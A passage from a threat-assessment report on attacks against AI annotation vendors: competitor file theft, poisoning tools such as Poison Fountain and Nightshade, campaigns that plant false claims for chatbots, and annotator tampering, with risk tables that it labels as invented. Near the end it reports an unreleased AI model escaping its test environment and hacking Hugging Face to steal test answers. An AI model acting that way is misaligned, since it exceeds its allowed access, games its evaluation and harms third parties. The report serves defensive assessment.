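
Vendors also want each other's secrets. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee in federal court in California. Scale accused the employee of downloading more than 100 confidential documents about its customers and strategy while talking to Mercor, then trying to win one of Scale's largest customers for their new employer.

Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. It acknowledged that the employee had old Scale documents in a personal Google Drive, but said nobody at Mercor had accessed them. It is unclear how the case ended. Scale had an obvious interest in accusing a fast-growing rival just after losing customers, so the complaint alone is weak evidence that Mercor used any of Scale's files. But both companies agreed that a departing employee had left Scale with files about customers.

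The documents in this case would have been useful to a rival trying to win the vendor's customers. A rival that knew what a customer was paying, which projects had gone badly and who made the decisions could offer a better deal. The同 documents might also contain the customer's own secrets, so a theft aimed only at winning business could still expose a lab's plans.

### Why competitors would rather learn than tamper

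Almost any lab would benefit from knowing what a competitor has ordered. The orders might show that a rival has found a promising use for AI in insurance, or save a lab months of failed attempts at writing a grader. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warned after Mercor's breach that the American labs' advantage from specialised data was disappearing. A lab a few months behind has the most to gain, because it can skip experiments the leader has already run.

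A lab can learn much of this lawfully by hiring a vendor's staff, buying its standard products or investing in it. Even a competitor willing to break the law could try these easier methods before stealing files.

Rival labs have much less reason to tamper with the data. A lab that spoiled OpenAI's data would bear all the legal risk but share the benefit of OpenAI's delay with Google, Anthropic and every other competitor. The delay might also be short, since labs test purchased data and could reject the bad delivery. If caught, the rival could face prosecution, a large lawsuit and the loss of business customers who no longer trusted its products.

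An owner has even more to lose. If Meta had used Scale to sabotage Google, discovery could have destroyed Scale, in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion. Someone would also have had to alter the data and get it past Scale's reviewers, and anyone involved could later have talked. People often move between vendors and labs, so a witness might soon work for the lab that was sabotaged.

A rival vendor has a more plausible motive. Labs blacklist suppliers of bad data, so a vendor could win a competitor's customers by making the competitor's deliveries fail. It wouldn't need to plant a backdoor or even affect a finished model. A few dishonest annotators producing convincing but worthless annotations might be enough to damage a small project, and the customer would probably blame carelessness. There is no well-documented case of this, and hiring away the project's best people would do similar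 harm legally.

Several changes could make tampering more attractive. A lab that believed a rival was about to gain a permanent lead might accept risks that would be foolish in an ordinary market. A company close to bankruptcy would have less to lose from a lawsuit, and one backed by a foreign government might be hard to sue at all. If AI systems took over most of a vendor's writing and checking, an attacker would need fewer human accomplices. An assessor should therefore review this rating after any sudden change in the competition between labs, as well as after any incident at the vendor.

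The following ratings apply to a large American vendor over the next few years. They use NIST's scales and cover only conduct that breaks a law or a contract.

| Competitor and goal | Capability | Intent | Targeting of vendors | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival vendor: theft | Moderate | Moderate | High | Likely |
| Rival lab: theft | High | Moderate | Moderate | Possible |
| Rival vendor: tampering | Low | High | Low | Unlikely |
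| Rival lab: tampering | High | High | Very low | Very unlikely |

A rival vendor rates high for targeted theft because it already follows particular competitors and their staff closely. A rival lab is more capable of tampering than most criminals, since it knows how labs train models and can test an attack on a powerful model of its own. It is unlikely to tamper almost entirely because of its incentives.

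### How to test a vendor's independence

Vendors routinely promise to keep clients' work separate. A client should ask how the vendor makes sure of it and see the records.

| What to check | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A list of shareholders, lenders and investors in negotiation | A rival lab has a large stake, or the vendor won't name its owners |
| Board | The directors' other jobs and the reports they receive | A director works for a rival and sees figures for individual clients |
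| Staff moves | Where key staff came from, where leavers went and when they lost access | A former manager of the client's project now works for a rival and kept files |
| Shared teams | The people with access to the client's work, and their other projects | One manager or engineer handles competing labs' orders |
| Resale rights | A list of what the vendor may reuse, adapt or sell again | The contract covers finished data but not the grading rules or software behind it |

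The size of a stake is a poor measure of influence. Meta held less than half of Scale, reportedly without votes, but clients still worried because Scale's founder had moved to Meta and the two companies had commercial ties. A client should also find out how much of a vendor's revenue comes from each rival. A lab that provides 40 percent of the revenue may be able to demand favours that a small shareholder could not. The vendor may have good reason to refuse to name its customers, but it can still disclose what share of its revenue comes from the largest.

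The Chinese vendor UniPat shows why a client should also ask about future investors. Alibaba was reportedly going to lead an investment in it, with Tencent joining. 硅星人Pro reports that UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, previously worked on training Alibaba's models. A competing lab such as DeepSeek would have reason to ask what either investor could see. Two rival investors might restrain each other, since neither would want its own orders exposed, but that would do little to protect a lab with no stake.

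Surge has no outside investors, which removes one source of pressure, but a client can't tell from this whether the same engineer can open both Anthropic's and Google's files. The founder of such a company also answers to fewer people, so an outside director may never have examined how the company keeps its clients' work separate.

Conflicts can also involve a vendor's own executives. Dina reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment start-up that Mercor's chief executive had personally backed. The investment doesn't suggest that anyone misused data. But an executive who has invested in another company may want to help it, so the vendor's clients should know whether the two companies share staff or products. After an acquisition, clients of both companies should check that their old contracts still restrict who can see their work.

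When an employee leaves a vendor, the date they lost access is more useful than a signed promise of secrecy. A client can ask the vendor to compare that date with records of the person's last downloads, a check that would have been relevant in the dispute between Scale and Mercor. Banning people from ever working for a competitor would be unfair and is largely unenforceable in California, where many vendors are based. A vendor could instead keep a manager who has just left one lab's project off a rival's similar project for several months.

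Separate teams cost more, and a start-up with fifteen employees probably can't provide them. A lab could give such a company only work that the lab wouldn't mind a competitor seeing, or have the company's staff work inside the lab's own systems. Working inside the lab's systems limits the files staff can take, but they could still share what they remember.

Resale rights need the most precise wording, because an environment has several parts. A lab might reasonably let a vendor resell a copy of an office program while keeping exclusive rights to the tasks and graders it specified. If the contract bars only the resale of "the dataset", the vendor may believe it can sell the grader. The lab should also ask whether the vendor had the right to sell the material. TechCrunch reports that Mercor was looking for a start-up executive able to authorise access to a large body of their company's working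 code. Someone with that authority can sell access legitimately, but an ordinary employee who uploaded the same code would be giving the vendor stolen property, and the lab might train on it without knowing it was stolen.

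## Ideological groups that want to change or spoil AI models

Unlike competitors, most ideological groups have more reason to change a vendor's data than to read it, because a copy of a lab's grading rules does little for a cause. A group might want a model to favour its cause, for example by giving the answers it prefers about a religion or a candidate. Or it might want to make models worse, to slow AI development or punish the companies behind it. These aims conflict, because a biased model only helps a cause if people keep using and trusting it.

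Groups have openly pursued both aims on the public internet, but there is no documented case of one trying either through an annotation vendor.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and text meant to end up in AI companies' training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to December 2025, and it became widely known the next month. Website owners can set up their sites to pass its output to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training.

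On its website, the project agrees with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Futurism quotes the site as adding, "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, so only weapons are left. The member also said that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If this unconfirmed claim is true, people who may have had inside access chose to run a public website.

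The faulty material is fairly convincing. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples in August 2026, checked 322 by hand, and found broken logic, invented facts or similar faults in 68 percent of those. They also ran the code through StarCoder2's filters, a published set that developers can use to clean code before training. The filters passed 93.6 percent of it, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of the prose passed, depending on the filters, which mostly rejected it for its format rather than its errors.

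Few crawlers seem to have collected the service's output. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use, captured it only 14 times in the first half of 2026, always from the service developer's own site. By contrast, the archive held roughly 40,000 English-language items from Russia's Pravda network by November 2025, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so its effect is unknown, but fourteen documents are very unlikely to have a noticeable effect. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments worked because they all trained the model to give the same response to the same signal, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary between documents.

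A vendor that builds coding tasks from public code could still take in such material by accident. Another tool, Slopinator, packages poisoned code as ordinary-looking projects and uploads them to GitHub. If the vendor runs the code before turning it into a task, it would probably catch much of the broken logic.

### Nightshade

The idea of spoiling data as a protest is older than ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers that the public use its data as a bargaining chip. People could withhold it in a "data strike" or contribute meaningless or harmful data. An essay in Stuff (2026) treats data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience and compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute.

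Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture so that, for example, a cow still looks like a cow to people but teaches a model something closer to a handbag. The researchers wanted to protect artists by making it more expensive to train on unlicensed pictures than to pay for licences, not to stop AI development. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in five days.

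In early tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responded to a chosen prompt. The original paper, *Nightshade* (2023), also tested ways for a developer to find the altered images. One method caught fewer than 32 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the clean ones.

Later research found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training, and sometimes when they simply enlarge the images. In 2025 another research team introduced LightShed, which recognised Nightshade images with 99.98 percent accuracy in the team's tests. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed estimates the pattern Nightshade added and subtracts it from the picture. Nightshade may still protect artists from developers who don't use such tools, but there is no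 public evidence that it has damaged a commercial image generator.

### Why activists have little need of a vendor

Poison Fountain and Nightshade both act on data that AI companies scrape from the public internet, so people can use them without breaking into a vendor or getting a job there. Someone without a website could post comments on other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that such comments can reach training data, and detected comments on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 Common Crawl pages it scanned.

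It is even easier to influence chatbots that search the web while answering. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely named its author the best tech reporter at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within a day. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, because a day is too short for them to have been trained on it.

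Activists have used the same weakness. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai like to spread the story that US Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answers falsely reported that Vance had given President Trump fatal rabies (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*). By August the group had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison.

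Political campaigners can use this method too. Johnson (2026) reports in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that someone set up fake local news sites in at least 14 US states. The sites allow AI companies' crawlers in and repeat hundreds of times that a certain candidate is the stronger choice on housing, taxes or another issue. The AI search engine Perplexity cited one of them as its first source for an answer. VisionHeight, the security firm that found the sites, did not say who was responsible, so the motive could be ideological or commercial.

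Tampering with a vendor's data has one advantage over these methods, because a change that survives training doesn't depend on what the model finds in a search. But an activist who can influence a chatbot's answers in a day has little reason to spend months working as an annotator.

### Organised entry into annotation work

As of 2026, no activist, religious or political group is publicly known to have sent members into annotation work to change a model, or to have attacked an annotation vendor. As with angry annotators, the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that there have been none.

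The closest thing to a plan is an online proposal to influence annotators through advertising. Its author, who is concerned about AI safety, wants the ads to teach annotators how their choices affect a model's behaviour, and thinks this would work better than placing safety advocates in annotation jobs. The proposal describes open persuasion, and there is no sign that anyone carried it out.

Annotators in Kenya have also formed the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh secrecy agreements, according to 404 Media. These are ordinary labour demands, and it would be a serious mistake for a vendor to treat them as a security threat.

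Ideological groups have infiltrated other workplaces. In the 1970s members of the Church of Scientology took jobs at the US tax authority and other agencies and copied files about the church. The operation ran for several years before the FBI exposed it, and eleven people were convicted. Animal rights activists have often taken jobs on farms and in slaughterhouses to film the conditions. Both groups wanted information, and the activists wanted to publish it. An activist inside a vendor may therefore be more likely to leak embarrassing documents than to alter labels.

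### The comparison with Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful comparison because it also relies on a large, open crowd. In 2008 CAMERA, a pro-Israel organisation, recruited volunteers by email to edit articles about the Middle East. The emails included advice to work on unrelated articles first, so that other editors would trust the volunteers. A pro-Palestinian website published the emails within weeks, and Wikipedia's administrators barred several of the people involved.

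A group can last longer where there are fewer people to oppose it. Administrators with far-right sympathies dominated the small Croatian edition of Wikipedia for about a decade, until 2020. An organised group of annotators would have the best chance of succeeding on a subject or in a language that few other annotators cover.

In other respects annotation is much harder to capture:

| | Wikipedia | Annotation vendor |
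|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Almost anyone, often without an account | People who pass identity checks and tests |
| Who chooses the work | The editor | The vendor |
| What keeps people there | Interest in the subject | Pay, which stops when reviewers reject the work |
| How others check it | Volunteers may correct it later | Reviewers check it, and several people may judge the same item |

The vendor's control over assignments does the most to limit a group's influence. Thirty activists could all edit the same Wikipedia article. But if they joined a pool of 30,000 annotators and the vendor chose three people at random to judge each item, they would be the majority on about three items in a million. In a specialist project with 300 annotators, they would be the majority on nearly 3 percent. Real projects don't always collect three judgements, and usually only one person writes a demonstration,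 but small specialist projects still deserve more attention than large general ones.

### Access, skill and staying power

Open recruitment makes it easy for members of an ideological group to apply for annotation work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes a recruiter for Scale's platform Outlier contacting a recent journalism graduate who had never heard of the company. Outlier relies on automated sign-up to grow quickly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. New workers then face qualification exams, training and monitoring, as *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports. These checks have some effect. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. But a dishonest opinion is probably harder to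 detect than the use of a chatbot.

A small group could write enough poisoned demonstrations to plant a backdoor. Writing 250 of them would take an estimated 750 hours, or 25 hours each for thirty people. The vendor would have to assign them all to the same suitable project, and its reviewers would have to miss an oddity that appeared 250 times. Making a model worse at everything would take far more people.

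Some activists have the necessary technical skill. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026. The project seems to depend heavily on this one person, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit group. The group has many followers, but their number is a poor guide to how many people would spend months doing competent paid work for a company they oppose. A strict opponent of AI may also object to helping a lab at all.

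Activists usually want attention, to recruit supporters and put pressure on companies, so they would find it hard to keep tampering secret until a lab has trained and released a model. If a group announced its success early, the lab could discard the data, but waiting would give any member with second thoughts time to expose the plan. The Scientologists' years inside government agencies suggest that a disciplined organisation could keep such a secret better than an online forum could.

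### Worry about AI is no evidence of sabotage

Half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. If the same share of Mercor's 30,000 active contractors felt this way, that would be about 15,000 people. A vendor that treated this concern as a warning sign would suspect half its workforce without learning who, if anyone, wanted to cause harm.

Supporting a pause in AI development is not evidence that someone intends to sabotage AI models. Most people who want a pause openly ask governments or companies for one, and many are researchers trying to make AI safer. Poison Fountain cites Hinton's warnings, but Hinton has called for regulation and more safety research, not sabotage.

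People who dislike AI can also do careful work on it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes an interview with someone who rates answers for Google. The rater thought the world did not need the model, but praised colleagues for doing "a lot of great writing work" on it.

People rarely discuss data poisoning, even in online groups devoted to arguments about AI. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts, most of them from general AI forums, and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed some action against AI. Only 151 of these involved data poisoning, excluding posts about tools such as Nightshade that alter images. The search missed many actions that don't involve a named tool, but the result gives no reason to suspect ordinary critics of AI.

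### Deliberate slant and honest disagreement

Annotators often disagree because a question has no single correct answer. Three members of Zhang's team, all experienced in research on online abuse, independently judged whether posts from the argumentative groups were toxic. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When three researchers judged whether Poison Fountain's output contained errors, their agreement was 0.92. A vendor should expect more disagreement about values than about facts, even among careful people.

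Suppose an annotator who opposes zoos compares two answers about them. If the instructions ask which answer is better, choosing the one that criticizes zoos is honest judgement. If they ask only about factual accuracy, marking down a correct answer because it defends zoos is a mistake, though perhaps an unconscious one. It is tampering if the annotator knows the answer is accurate and marks it down to change the model.

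The label is the same in all of these situations, so an investigator needs other evidence. It can help to ask the annotator for reasons, or to have them judge a similar item with the political sides reversed. Agreement among annotators who share a religion would mean very little, because people with the same values tend to reach the same conclusions. Near-identical explanations from supposedly unconnected accounts would be more suspicious, and written instructions from a campaign would be strong evidence.

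A group could also encourage its supporters to take annotation jobs and give their honest opinions. Supporters who followed the instructions would not be tampering, but they could make the data less representative. The client can correct this by recruiting people with a wider range of views. Dismissing annotators for their beliefs would be unfair, might break discrimination laws and could bias the data in the other direction.

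### Ratings

These ratings are for non-state ideological groups acting through a large American vendor over the next few years. The first three columns use NIST's scales. The last two show the chance that some group will try and the chance that an attempt will noticeably change a frontier model.

| Aim | Capability | Intent | Targeting of vendors | Likelihood of an attempt | Likelihood of a noticeable effect |
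|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a model favour a cause | Low | Moderate | Very low | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Make models worse | Low | High | Very low | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

An attempt to promote a cause is more likely than an attempt to damage AI, because there are many causes and a single annotator can try to promote one. Someone who mainly wants to damage AI can use a public tool such as Poison Fountain without doing any work for a lab. The capability ratings describe a typical group, but a few skilled developers would rate moderate.

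Both effect ratings should be higher for a small specialist project, particularly one in a language with few annotators. The targeting ratings would rise if a group began telling its members which vendors to apply to. If a state is secretly paying or directing the group, the assessor should use the ratings for that state.

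## Ranking the attackers and judging who was responsible

A lab with a limited budget can't tell from the ratings so far whether to worry more about a spy at its vendor or a cheating annotator. To compare the classes of attacker, an assessor can start with what each has done, though the public record is short and has large gaps.

### The public record

| Class | What it has done to an annotation vendor | How firm the evidence is |
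|---|---|---|
| States | Nothing publicly known | No cases to judge |
| Criminals | Copied data from Mercor in March 2026 | Mercor confirms the theft, but accounts of what clients lost differ |
| Criminals | Broke into Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company | The company confirms the break-in; the amount taken is the thieves' own figure |
| Insiders | Took pay for spam and chatbot-written work | Strong, from internal documents and several workers |
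| Insiders | Chose the worst answers on purpose, in one annotator's account | Weak, from one anonymous person |
| Competitors | Allegedly gained Scale's files through an employee who moved to Mercor | Mercor accepts that the employee had old files, but denies that anyone at Mercor opened them |
| Ideological groups | Nothing publicly known | No cases to judge |

Telus Digital sells AI data services alongside customer support and content moderation, according to teiss. In March 2026 the company said someone had entered a limited number of its systems, according to *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft* (Constantinescu, 2026). The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have copied nearly a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data. It is unclear whether this included any client's training data.

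There is no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately tampering with training data through a vendor. The closest is that of the annotator in the table, whom Cox interviewed. They had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. At other times they chose at random without paying attention. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. They were probably right, since a few scattered bad choices have little effect among many honest ones.

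Nobody has corroborated the account, but minor tampering is probably more common than the record suggests. Cox was investigating annotators' use of chatbots rather than tampering, and spoke to only four contractors. It would be surprising if one of those four were the only person who had ever done this. People who talk to reporters are not typical annotators, however, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common tampering is.

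The ByteDance intern's alleged sabotage happened at an AI developer rather than a vendor, but it shows how such an incident can stay private. ByteDance said the interference took place in June and July 2024 (TechNode, 2024). The company confirmed the intern's dismissal only in October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024).

Most companies that sell training environments are very small, but the table contains no incident at a company of that size. Criminals may find small vendors less attractive than Mercor, but a company with fifteen employees could also be breached without noticing.

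### Why theft comes to light more often than tampering

Extortionists reveal their own thefts when they ask for money. ShinyHunters demanded $65 million from Telus Digital, according to TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach*.

US state laws also require companies to notify people whose sensitive personal data has leaked, so some victims have to disclose attacks. Hackers took files from Paylogix, a company that manages employee benefits, in November 2025. The ransomware group Akira listed Paylogix on its website in January, and the company notified several state regulators in August (Greig 2026, *Employee benefits platform Paylogix says hackers stole financial and health data*).

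Sometimes a customer makes the theft public. In October 2026, criminals stole billing information and datasets from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. Notion, a workplace software company, then published its own notice that the breaches had affected some of its customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

Stolen data can also later reach people other than the original attackers. In August 2026 two security firms reported that the March attack on LiteLLM had exposed passwords and access keys from more than 2,500 organisations. One of the firms had obtained a 195-terabyte file to examine. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that an independent researcher, Kevin Beaumont, found that some of the keys still worked nearly five months after the attack, even though the organisation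 concerned insisted it had replaced them.

Altered labels rarely come to light in any of these ways. Someone who wants a backdoor to survive won't announce it. Preference labels contain no Social Security numbers, so a vendor that finds altered labels may have no legal duty to tell anyone but its client, and both companies might prefer to keep quiet. There is no stolen archive for a researcher to find. Anand (2026) points out in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred tampered files can escape notice in large, varied training data and stay there indefinitely.

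Most theft also goes undisclosed. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) recorded that Mercor was the first victim to confirm a breach, so nearly all of the other 2,500 organisations had said nothing a week after the attack. Some may not have known they had been breached. A spy would make no ransom demand and might leave personal data alone. The lack of known state theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, and the lack of known tampering is even weaker evidence that no tampering has happened.

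### A ranking with invented figures

NIST's and RAND's levels describe attackers, but an assessor who wants to compare a rare disaster with a common nuisance also needs to estimate the loss. A simple method is to multiply three numbers:

expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt in a year × chance that it succeeds × loss if it succeeds

**The figures in this table are invented** to show how the method works. They describe a lab that buys from one large vendor. A loss of 1 is the harm to the lab when one batch of cheated work gets through.

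| Attack | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State theft | 0.10 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.5 |
| State tampering | 0.01 | 0.3 | 500 | 1.5 |
| Criminal theft | 0.30 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Competitor learning the lab's plans | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Annotator fraud | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Competitor tampering | 0.001 | 0.3 | 200 | 0.06 |
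| Ideological tampering | 0.02 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.05 |

State theft and state tampering tie for first place in expected loss. With these figures, a state would succeed in stealing from the vendor about once in 20 years and in tampering about once in 333 years. But a lab that could survive a loss of 30 and not a loss of 500 should worry more about tampering.

The ranking also depends on whose losses the assessor counts. Dina reports that Mercor lost Meta's business after its breach, so a vendor might rank criminal theft higher. Annotators might rank it first, because criminals are more likely than a foreign lab to misuse their identity documents.

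Putting numbers on the risks can reveal where they conflict with the verbal ratings. The earlier rating for state theft was "likely" within a few years, but a chance of 0.10 a year comes to only 27 percent over three years, which few people would call likely. An assessor who stands by that rating should use a higher number. At 0.30 a year, or about 66 percent over three years, the expected loss from state theft would be 4.5, and it would rank first on its own.

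### How one uncertain number changes the order

The least certain of the important numbers is the chance that a state attempts tampering. This table changes only that figure.

| Chance of an attempt in a year | Expected yearly loss from state tampering | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15 | Fifth |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | Joint first |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | First |

State tampering ranks fifth if the yearly chance of an attempt is between 0.0004 and 0.003, and first if it is above 0.01. The order therefore depends on whether a state would try about once in 333 years or once in 100, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell these apart.

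The lack of known cases doesn't settle it either. Suppose that twelve large vendors have each operated for five years, or 60 vendor-years in total, and that someone would have noticed and reported every attempt. If the true chance of an attempt on a given vendor were 0.05 a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts. If people reported only one attempt in five, that chance would rise to about 55 percent. The lack of known cases is therefore quite compatible with the highest figure in the table.

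The chance of success and the size of the loss are also guesses. If the lab's tests caught most altered data, making success ten times less likely, the expected loss would fall tenfold, as it would if attempts were ten times rarer. An assessor should vary each number separately, then try several unfavourable values together.

### What a lab can still decide

A lab can make many decisions without knowing the correct ranking of attackers. Suppose it lets fewer people at the vendor see its instructions, and this halves the chance of success for state theft, criminal theft and a competitor learning its plans. With the invented figures, the lab would save 1.3 a year. The change would be worth making if it cost less than that, however likely tampering was.

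Paying independent experts to recheck deliveries is a harder choice. If rechecking cost 0.5 a year and halved the chance of successful state tampering, it would pay for itself only if the chance of an attempt were above about 0.007 a year. The lab would need to judge only whether the chance was above or below that threshold.

Rechecking would also catch some annotator fraud and some tampering by competitors and ideological groups. If it halved those losses too, it would save another 0.28 a year and lower the threshold to about 0.003. Because rechecking also deals with a common problem, it is easier to justify than a measure aimed only at a rare attack.

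Some precautions are cheap enough to take anyway. A lab can keep an untouched copy of every delivery and record which models trained on it. The copies would help it investigate tampering and repair honest mistakes. A lab that does neither may be unable to find out what happened, even if it later spends a lot on an investigation.

### Whether bad labels are deliberate

If a lab finds a batch of preference labels in which annotators often chose the worse answer, an investigator should first estimate how likely it is that this was deliberate. Honest work contains many errors. *Minority Reports* (2025) reviews earlier research that found significant errors in up to 10 percent of items in even well-known test datasets. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and inadequate training among American data workers, all of which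 could produce bad labels without malice.

Assume that only one suspicious batch in 100 is deliberate. This figure is invented too, since nobody has measured the real one. The odds of intent are then 1 to 99. The investigator notices that nearly all the wrong labels favour one company's products, and that they come from annotators who joined the vendor in the same week. Suppose that the pattern in the products is five times likelier if someone intended the errors, and the pattern in the joining dates is four times likelier. If the two clues are independent, the investigator can multiply:

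1/99 × 5 × 4 = 20/99

Odds of 20 to 99 mean 20 chances in 119, or 17 percent. Both clues raise the probability of intent, but an innocent explanation is still much more likely.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 suspicious batches, 100 are deliberate and 9,900 are innocent. If half of the deliberate batches show the product clue, and 40 percent of those also show the joining-date clue, 20 deliberate batches show both. If 10 percent of the innocent batches show the product clue, and 10 percent of those also show the joining-date clue, 99 innocent batches show both. An innocent batch is less likely to show both clues, but there are far more innocent batches.

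The clues may also share a cause. Perhaps the vendor gave everyone who joined that week a faulty guide to those products. That one honest mistake would explain both clues, so the second would add less evidence than it seemed to. If the clues together multiply the odds by only 8 instead of 20, the odds of intent are 8 to 99, a 7 percent chance. An investigator should therefore look for a single innocent cause before multiplying the weights of the two clues.

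The starting odds matter just as much. If independent clues together multiply the odds of intent by 20, starting odds of 1 to 9 give a 69 percent chance of intent, while odds of 1 to 999 give 2 percent. Two investigators could agree on every clue and still reach opposite conclusions if they started from different odds, so a report should state its starting odds.

Some evidence is strong enough to outweigh a low starting probability. Suppose the vendor's records show that someone outside the company logged in and changed the labels, and that such a record is 100 times more likely if the changes were deliberate than if they were not. That record and two independent clues worth 20 would bring the chance of intent to about 95 percent. Searching for such a record would usually be a better use of time than collecting more odd labels from the same batch.

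A lab doesn't have to be 95 percent sure that labels were altered deliberately before acting. At 17 percent, discarding the batch makes sense if the harm from training on deliberately altered labels would be more than about six times the cost of replacing them. At 7 percent, the harm would have to be more than about 13 times the cost. Dismissing the annotators is harder to justify, because even at 17 percent the lab would probably be punishing people for an honest mistake.

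Similar reasoning applies to annotators suspected of using chatbots. One document that Cox obtained tells a vendor's reviewers, "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." This is good advice if the clues are independent, but repetitive wording and distinctive punctuation may both be part of one person's normal style. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, so that annotators won't learn how to hide their chatbot use. That may help catch cheats, but it also prevents honest annotators from explaining themselves.

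A model's bad behaviour is not strong evidence of intent either. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A vendor whose programmers wrote careless code might cause a weaker version of this effect by accident. Investigators who started from the model's answers might look for someone who taught it to be malicious, when the cause was a poorly checked coding project.

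### Working out who was responsible

Even if someone deliberately altered the labels, it may remain unclear who did it. The claim that a particular state did it is also less likely to be true than the claim that somebody did. For example, if there is a 17 percent chance that the alteration was deliberate, and that state is behind half of all deliberate cases, the chance that it was responsible is about 8 percent.

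Finding out how an attacker got in doesn't necessarily identify the attacker. After the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the company traced the break-in to a key that it had accidentally exposed in May and never cancelled. It could follow the intruder from that key to the malicious release, but the intruder remained unidentified (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Anyone who had found the key, whether a spy or a teenager, could have used it.

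Sometimes the attacker is someone the investigators had not considered. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the model was one of its own (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned off. The model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

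None of the five classes of attacker fits this case well. OpenAI could count as a competitor, but it had not chosen to attack anyone. An investigator limited to these five classes might have blamed a capable state or criminal group. Annotation vendors also hold test answers and automatic graders, so a similar accident could happen to one of them. An assessor should always include "none of these" among the possible explanations and give it a realistic probability.

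Competitors often benefit from an incident, which makes them suspects but doesn't show that they caused it. In February 2026 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging staff to steal xAI's secrets. The judge found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed a revised version in June, ruling that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A motive and a few job changes therefore prove little about a competitor's responsibility, though secrets may still have changed hands in this case.

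According to Claims Journal (2025), Scale's complaint against Mercor alleges that the employee met Mercor's chief executive while still working for Scale, and that other Mercor employees discussed Scale's strategies and products with him. If investigators found messages from those conversations in which Mercor asked for particular files, they would be much better evidence of its involvement than the customers it later gained.

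### False claims of responsibility

Someone who claims an attack may be lying about whether they did it, how much they took or whom they work for. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate because a larger theft justifies a larger ransom. When CPO Magazine reported on the Telus Digital case, the company had not confirmed receiving a ransom demand or named a culprit, so the petabyte figure rested on ShinyHunters' word.

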